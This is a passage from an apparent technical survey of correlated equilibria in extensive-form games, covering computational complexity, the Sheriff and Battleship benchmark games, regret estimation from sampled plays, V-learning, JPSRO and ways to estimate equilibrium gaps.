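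Another player has to name a part of a formula that the assignment makes true, so the device can reach the full value only if every assignment makes the formula true. Removing the bets for some variables lets the device choose their values in response to earlier ones. This extension makes the problem PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

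Florian Horn, one of the four researchers, later strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness, as Cheval and colleagues report in their November paper. Writing out the matrix of plans and running a linear program solves the problem in exponential time, so it is EXPTIME-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the proof needs no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

The best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium in matrix games, but harder in game trees when the device recommends whole plans. The threshold problem for Nash equilibria is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A computer can decide that with polynomial memory, which most researchers believe is not enough for EXPTIME-complete problems. The reversal can occur because independent players need only one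 short behaviour strategy each, while the device may have to coordinate exponentially many plans.

An earlier version of the study by Cheval and colleagues claimed that PSPACE-hardness also holds without chance moves, but they withdrew the claim after finding that one part of the construction didn't do what the proof needed. It is still unknown whether finding the best NFCE is harder than NP-hardness implies in games without chance moves or with only two players.

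### Sheriff and Battleship

*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* introduced two test games for these methods. In Sheriff, a smuggler secretly chooses how many illegal items to load, if any, and then offers the customs officer a bribe in each of several rounds. The officer answers each offer, but only the last round counts. If the officer lets the cargo through, the smuggler keeps the value of the goods minus the bribe. If the officer inspects it, the smuggler pays a fine for any illegal items, or receives compensation if there are none.

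Bribes, fines and compensation only move money between the two players, so their total payoff is the value of the goods that get through. The officer will let the cargo pass only if the bribe is worth at least the expected fine. The device therefore has to limit how much the smuggler loads. It can do this by using bribes in the early rounds as a passcode. A smuggler who loads more than recommended gets no further recommendations and has to guess which bribes to offer. A wrong offer reveals the deviation, and the device then recommends that the officer inspect the cargo. If the device picks each early bribe at random from four possible amounts, the smuggler has a one in four chance of guessing right in each early round.

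In Battleship, both players hide ships on a grid and take turns firing. Sinking a ship lowers its owner's payoff by more than it raises the attacker's, so the total payoff is highest if everyone misses. The device chooses where both ships go, so it can recommend shots at empty cells. If a player fires somewhere else, the device can punish that player, as in repeated Chicken, by recommending that the opponent fire at their ship.

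Even small versions of these games have large trees. Battleship on a 3 × 2 grid, with one single-cell ship per player and no repeated shots, has 191,916 leaves if each player gets three shots and 969,516 if each gets four. Sheriff with up to ten items, bribes from 0 to 3 and three rounds has 11 · 8³ = 5,632 leaves.

Zhang and colleagues found the best equilibrium in seconds for both three-shot Battleship and Sheriff with three rounds and a maximum bribe of 3. Earlier methods had not finished either game within six hours. Four-shot Battleship took less than an hour. Battleship and Sheriff are both triangle-free, so the original linear program also gives the right answer, but the network of routes was much faster to solve.

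### Devices that hear what the players know

The colour game becomes easy if both players report their coins to the device, because it can then tell them whether to name the same colour or different ones. Both players want to succeed, so neither has a reason to lie. They get 1 every time, the payoff that the linear program wrongly gave for an ordinary device.

Reports also make the best equilibrium easier to compute. A device that can use everything it has been told has perfect recall, so its strategy has a sequence form. The obedience constraints cover only one dishonest player at a time, which keeps the number of possible records small. Each record consists of a real position in the tree and a sequence that the dishonest player claims to have followed, so the number of records is at most the number of nodes times the total number of sequences. Zhang and Sandholm's polynomial-time algorithm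 uses this structure and works for any number of players and with private chance moves.

This method finds the best communication equilibrium, which can be worse than the best EFCE, as in the hiring game. The computation still takes polynomial time if players can prove what they report.

### A game between the device and a deviator

For a two-player tree, *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* recasts the search for an EFCE as a zero-sum game between the device, which chooses a correlation plan, and an imaginary deviator, which chooses a trigger and a continuation. The deviator wins whatever the player would gain from that deviation. Because an EFCE always exists, the device can limit the deviator's winnings to zero, and it does so exactly when its plan is an EFCE. The deviator can find a best response in one pass up the tree. Replacing this best response with linear inequalities yields von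 Stengel and Forges's linear program.

To require a total payoff of at least τ, we give the deviator one more option, which wins τ minus the total payoff. In Chicken with τ = 11, suppose the device recommends (yield, yield) with probability p and splits the rest equally between the two outcomes where only one driver yields. A driver gains 2p − 1 by always daring after being told to yield, and the total payoff falls short of 11 by 2 − 3p. The device does best with p = 0.6, where the gain and the shortfall both equal 0.2. The deviator can always win at least 0.2, so no correlated equilibrium has a total payoff of 11. With τ = 10.5, the device can prevent the deviator from winning more than zero. We can find the maximum total payoff by repeating the test with different values of τ.

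Zhang and colleagues instead multiply each deviation gain by a weight, which the deviator can raise without limit, and subtract the results from the goal. In Chicken, the right weight is 3/4 for each driver's switch from "yield" to "dare". The outcome where both yield is worth 12 − ¾ · 2 = 10.5, and an outcome where only one yields is worth 9 + ¾ · 2 = 10.5. The device cannot get more than 10.5, and the best equilibrium achieves this. With a weight of only 1/2, the device would do best to tell both drivers to yield every time, but both would disobey.

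The zero-sum form lets the device's strategy be built step by step. For two-player trees, Zhang and colleagues start with a short list of strategies. A linear program finds the best device in which one player's plan comes from a strategy on the list and the other player's strategy can adapt to it. A second program, with some yes-or-no variables, then searches for the strategies that would improve the result most and adds them to the list. This step can take exponential time, but the method needs much less memory than the full network when k is large. In one ridesharing game, it found the best EFCE in six minutes, while an earlier version that fixed in advance which player could adapt had not finished after six hours.

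Learning algorithms can also play the zero-sum game, with one learner for the device and another for the deviator. Farina and Sandholm compared learning with linear programming on a Goofspiel game with 1.4 million sequences and 36 million relevant pairs, though they sought any EFCE, not the best one. The linear program used about 200 gigabytes of memory and took 90 minutes to prepare. Each of its iterations took more than 20 minutes on 30 processor threads. A learning iteration took about six seconds, and the largest constraint violation fell to 0.01 after four minutes and to 0.001 after twelve.

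## Trees too large to write down

Most of the learning methods in the earlier sections require, after each round, the payoff that every one of a player's sequences would have earned. Computing these payoffs takes a pass over the whole tree. If the tree is too large for this, or exists only inside a simulator or a real market, the player has to estimate their regret from one play at a time, seeing only the information sets on its path and their own actions and payoffs.

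### Estimating regret from one play

In a version of the building game with only easy jobs, the contractor bids with probability 0.75 and agrees to 40% of requests for a discount, so "bid, agree" has weight 0.3. The client asks for a discount half the time. Methods of this kind usually count losses, meaning how far payoffs fall below the maximum, here 4. Agreeing to a discount gives a payoff of 2, so the loss is also 2. The total the learner needs for "bid, agree" is this loss times the probability that the client asks, or ½ · 2 = 1.

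The contractor can estimate this total without knowing the client's strategy. If the play ends with an agreed discount, the contractor records 2/0.3 = 6.67, and otherwise 0. The play ends that way with probability 0.3 · ½ = 0.15, so the record averages 0.15 · 6.67 = 1. In general, the estimate for action a at information set I is

(loss from I onward) / (weight of the sequence ending in a at I)

if the play passes through that action, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight includes only the player's own probabilities. Chance and the other players affect the estimate through how often play gets there.

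The division makes the average correct but increases the variance at information sets that the player rarely tries to reach. With a weight of 0.3, the variance is 0.15 · 6.67² − 1 = 5.7. If the weight were 0.003, the contractor would record 667 about once in 667 plays, and the variance would be 666. After 10,000 plays, the standard error of the average would be 0.26, compared with 0.024 for a weight of 0.3.

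Players therefore need to explore, and a balanced strategy does this better than choosing actions uniformly. It chooses each action in proportion to the number of later information sets the action leads to. Suppose one action leads to a single information set and another leads to 99, depending on what the opponent does. The total error depends on a sum over these information sets, where each contributes its weight under the player's strategy divided by its weight under exploration. With uniform exploration, the sum is 99/0.5 = 198 for a player who always takes the second action. Balanced exploration chooses the two actions with probabilities 1% and 99%, so the sum is 1/0.01 = 100 for a player who always takes the first action and 99/0.99 = 100 for one who always takes the second.

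### Disobeying several times

Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, gave the first method with a proven bound on the number of plays needed to learn an EFCE, using balanced exploration. They also defined the K-EFCE, in which a player keeps receiving recommendations until they have disobeyed K times. K = 0 gives an NFCCE and K = 1 gives an EFCE. If K is at least the number of moves a player makes, recommendations never stop, and the player can use any of the behavioural deviations described by Morrill and colleagues.

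In the earlier guessing game, a player gains nothing under an EFCE by entering against the device's advice. With K = 2, that player still hears the matching instruction and gets 1.5 instead of 1, so the gap rises from 0 to 0.5. Song and colleagues show that for every K there is a game in which some device has a gap of zero at K but at least 1/3 at K + 1.

The cost rises because a learner has to guard against every memory that a disobedient player could have. Let X be the number of a player's information sets, A the number of actions at each and H the number of moves per play. If the players can compute all payoffs after each round, the number of rounds is of order

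C(H, K) · X · Aᴷ / ε²,

where C(H, K) counts the ways to choose which K of the H moves are disobedient. With sampled plays, the bound is larger by another factor of C(H, K) · A. With ten moves and ten actions each, the factors that multiply X/ε² are as follows, leaving out logarithms, further powers of H and the number of players.

| Disobedient moves allowed | All payoffs known | Sampled plays |
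|---|---|---|
| 0 (NFCCE) | 1 | 10 |
| 1 (EFCE) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 2 million |
| 3 | 120,000 | 144 million |
| 10 (no limit) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |

The extra plays may be unnecessary if the device's operator can edit the plans. The operator can make the same edit that turns an EFCE into an AFCE with the same outcome, replacing the instructions at every point that a player's own plan rules out reaching with fixed ones. Players who disobey then learn nothing from later instructions, so a device with a full EFCE gap of ε has the same gap for every larger K. *On the Outcome Equivalence of Extensive-Form and Behavioral Correlated Equilibria* (2024) studies this relationship between the two ends of the scale.

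### Needing fewer plays

The method of Song and colleagues needs many plays for each update. To estimate the value of a disobedient move, a player follows their current strategy up to that move, explores from there to the information set in question, and then returns to the current strategy. Meanwhile, the other players must keep their strategies fixed. With two players, ten moves and K = 1, one update takes 3 · 2 · 10 · 10 = 600 plays. The method therefore suits a simulator better than a market where opponents change between plays.

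*Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* gives an algorithm that updates after every play and works against changing opponents. The algorithm controls the variance by adding a small amount to the denominator of each estimate. Adding 0.01 would make the contractor whose "bid, agree" has weight 0.003 record 2/0.013 = 154 instead of 667. The average estimate falls from 1 to 0.23. This error is large but useful, because it makes rarely tried actions appear to lose less than they do, so the learner tries them more often. At a weight of 0.3, the average falls only to 0.97. In the actual algorithm, the addition varies between sequences and triggers, and depends on the balanced exploration weights.

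The number of plays needed for an EFCE falls from the order of m · H⁶ · X · A²/ε², where m is the number of players, to H⁴ · X · A/ε². For five rounds of Chicken with each round's payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the number falls from 4.3 billion to 43 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve on this except in the constants, the logarithms and the power of H, because even an NFCCE requires on the order of X · A/ε² plays. However, the newer result uses the single-trigger gap, while Song and colleagues bound the full gap.

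Both methods still store numbers for every information set. Twenty rounds of Chicken have about 370 billion information sets per player, so larger trees need a shorter description of the players' strategies.

### Markov games and V-learning

In a Markov game, many histories can lead to the same state, so players can learn one strategy for each state instead of one for each history. Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall's correlated Q-learning, from 2003, was an early method of this kind. In every state, it estimates each player's value for every combination of actions, computes a correlated equilibrium of the game defined by those values, and uses the equilibrium payoffs to update the values of earlier states. With ten players and ten actions each, it must store ten billion values per player for every state.

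*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this table. For each state and stage, each player stores a single value V(s) and a bandit learner, a learning algorithm that receives only the payoffs of the actions it takes. On each visit to a state, the player does the following:

1. Draw an action from the bandit learner's current lottery, and observe the payoff r and the next state s′.
2. Replace V(s) with (1 − α) · V(s) + α · (r + V(s′) + bonus), capped at the largest payoff still possible.
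3. Report r + V(s′) to the bandit learner as the result of the action.

On the t-th visit, α is (H + 1)/(H + t), where H is now the number of stages. This gives recent visits more weight, which helps because early estimates of the values of later states are poor. The bonus keeps the values of rarely visited states high and shrinks as visits accumulate.

From each player's point of view, the others are part of a changing environment. A bandit learner can handle any such changes, with regret that depends only on the player's own number of actions, so the number of plays needed doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players. With H stages, S states and at most A actions per player, V-learning needs on the order of H⁵ · S · A/ε² plays to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. With bandit learners that have low swap regret, it needs H⁵ · S · A²/ε² to find a correlated equilibrium. The best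 earlier bound was H⁴ · S² · ∏Aᵢ/ε², where Aᵢ is player i's number of actions. For ten players with ten actions each, ten stages and 100 states, the three bounds are 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁸, each divided by ε². Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, independently reached a coarse equilibrium with a similar method, but their bound has one more factor of H.

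The players train without communicating, and to use the result as a correlation device they need to share only a random seed. They use the seed to pick a past play, and then at each state to pick an earlier visit to that state, with recent visits more likely. Each player draws an action from the lottery they used on that visit, and the procedure continues from the play in which the visit occurred.

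The coarse version is an NFCCE. In the other version, a player sees each recommendation when they reach its state and can replace it, using everything that has happened so far. Recommendations continue after disobedience, but the replacement rule can't depend on earlier recommendations that the player ignored. Anagnostides and colleagues describe such notions as akin to the EFCE and weaker than an NFCE. The separate algorithm described earlier is the one they gave for the NFCE.

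Merging histories also limits what the device can do. Repeated Chicken has just one state per round, so V-learning's device can't punish a driver who dared earlier. Over two rounds, this limits the drivers' total payoff to at most 21, compared with 22.5 for a device that can use the history. Including the history in the state would remove this limit but bring back the exponential growth.

Anagnostides and colleagues also review limits proved by others. In 2023 Dylan Foster and co-authors showed that it is hard to compute coarse correlated equilibria of Markov games as short lists of independent strategies, so efficient learners can't in general achieve low regret over whole plays. V-learning avoids this limit because its device picks a new visit at every state, which mixes far more combinations than there are plays in the record. It also relies on a fixed number of stages. In games that can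 go on forever with discounted payoffs, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is hard if the strategies must depend only on the state.

### Growing a small game

A neural network can represent a strategy without a separate entry for each information set or state. Joint policy-space response oracles (JPSRO) tre each such strategy as a single action in a small matrix game. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) describe the following loop in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*.

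1. Start with one policy, meaning a complete strategy, for each player.
2. Compute or estimate the payoffs for every combination of the policies found so far.
3. Find a correlated equilibrium of this matrix.
4. For each policy that the device might recommend to a player, find that player's best response in the full game, given what the recommendation reveals about the others.
5. Add the new policies and return to step 2. If no response gains anything, stop.

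In the building game, suppose the contractor's first policy is to decline every job and walk away from discounts, and the client's is to ask for a discount. The contractor's best response is to bid on easy jobs and agree to the discount, which raises their payoff from 0 to 1. The client cannot gain yet because no bids arrive. In the next pass, the device recommends the contractor's new policy. The client gets 2 by asking for a discount and would get 1 by accepting, so neither player can gain and the loop stops. It has used two of the contractor's 16 plans and one of the client's two.

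The result is an NFCE, because players receive whole policies. A version that needs less computation finds one response per player to the others' overall mixture and reaches an NFCCE. Both versions converge because the game has finitely many plans and every pass that doesn't end the loop adds at least one new plan. In the worst case, this takes exponential time. The number of policies can also double with every pass in the NFCE version, so Marris and colleagues suggest responding to only some recommendations on each pass. They prove that the loop still converges if it keeps returning to every policy that the device continues to recommend.

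This proof requires exact best responses. Suppose the contractor's learner improves a strategy by changing one decision at a time. As in the earlier AFCE example, no single change to the starting policy helps. The loop would stop at once and output the policy as an equilibrium, although the contractor could gain 1 by changing more than one decision. When the learner is weak, stopping shows only that the learner found no improvement.

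The equilibrium chosen in step 3 affects which responses the loop trains next. One option is the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Another, introduced by Marris and colleagues, spreads probability as evenly as possible by minimising the sum of squared probabilities. In a single round of Chicken, drivers following this second equilibrium crash 15% of the time and get 4.24 each on average, compared with 5.25 under the first. The second is meant for training responses against many different opponents, and one can pick an equilibrium with a higher payoff from the final matrix.

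Each experiment ran for up to six hours. In three-player Kuhn poker, several ways of choosing the equilibrium reached an NFCCE within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, two players each receive a secret item, exchange one signal and succeed only if they then propose compatible trades. With three items, all the exact coarse-equilibrium solvers reached the best total payoff, while solvers from earlier versions of the method did not. In Sheriff, the loop also found the highest total payoff of any NFCCE. To isolate the effect of the solver, the researchers computed all payoffs and best responses by traversing the whole tree. The results therefore don't show how well the loop works with neural networks, which the researchers left to later work.

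### Training the device itself

Neural networks can also be used in the zero-sum game between a device and a deviator. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) takes this approach to find the best equilibrium. One network can represent the device, and another can represent each player's deviations. Both can be trained on sampled plays without storing the tree in memory.

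The device then gains by exploiting any weakness in the deviator. If the deviator in Chicken never learns to dare after a recommendation to yield, the device will tell both drivers to yield every time and report a total of 12 instead of 10.5. In a large game nobody knows the true maximum, so a surprisingly high total could mean only that the deviator missed a profitable deviation.

Recent work also drops the assumption that the device knows the players' payoffs. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), a moderator knows only which actions the agents have and sees what they do after each recommendation. The paper covers agents who always choose a best response and agents who make mistakes but choose better actions with higher probability.

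In Chicken, a moderator who doesn't know the payoffs can learn about them by watching whether drivers obey. A driver who is told to yield, and who believes that the other will yield with probability q, expects 2 + 4q from yielding and 7q from daring, so the driver obeys if q is below 2/3. The moderator can try q = 1/2, where the driver obeys, then q = 3/4, where the driver disobeys, and keep halving the interval. Ten such tests locate the threshold to within 0.001. If drivers make mistakes, the moderator needs to repeat each test.

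Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend this kind of search to game trees. Their mediator knows the tree and its own objective but not the agents' payoffs, and sees only the leaf that each play reaches. It can pay agents as well as advise them. Learning the relevant payoff differences to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² plays, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm learns these differences, computes the mediator's best EFCE and steers the agents towards it. After T rounds, the shortfall from the best equilibrium and the agents' distance from following the recommendations directly are both of order T^(−1/4), while the average payment is of order T^(−1/8). Cutting the shortfall tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and cutting the average payment tenfold takes 100 million times as many.

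These guarantees would cover agents built on language models only if those agents responded to payoffs as the theorems assume.

### Estimating the gap

If nobody can compute a best response, the usual substitute is to train a deviator against the finished device.

1. Fix the device and let all players but one obey.
2. Train the remaining player to earn as much as possible, with exactly the information that the equilibrium concept allows.
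3. Freeze the trained strategy and measure its average payoff over new plays.
4. Subtract the average payoff from obeying, repeat for each player and take the largest difference.

New plays are needed because when a strategy is chosen for doing well on one set of plays, its score on that set is partly luck. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the gain measured from 40,000 plays with the deviation and 40,000 without it has a standard error of at most 0.0035. A measured gain of 0.02 would then be strong evidence that the gap is at least 0.013.

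The gap is the gain from the best allowed deviation. The trained strategy is just one candidate, so even an exact measurement of its gain gives only a lower bound on the gap. Measuring over more plays reduces the sampling error but doesn't improve the trained strategy. Suppose a profitable deviation needs 20 correct two-way choices in a row before it gains anything. A learner that starts with random moves will come across it about once in a million plays, and its measured gain may still be zero after a long training run.

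Running several different deviators and keeping the highest gain, measured on new plays, can raise the lower bound. It also helps to test the deviators on a device with a known flaw, or on a smaller version of the game whose exact gap is known. An upper bound requires an exact best response or a regret theorem whose conditions the run satisfied.

Reported gaps also differ in how they combine the players' gains. Marris and colleagues add up the gains of all players, while the gap ε used here is the largest gain of any one player. In a three-player game, their figure can be up to three times ε for the same device.
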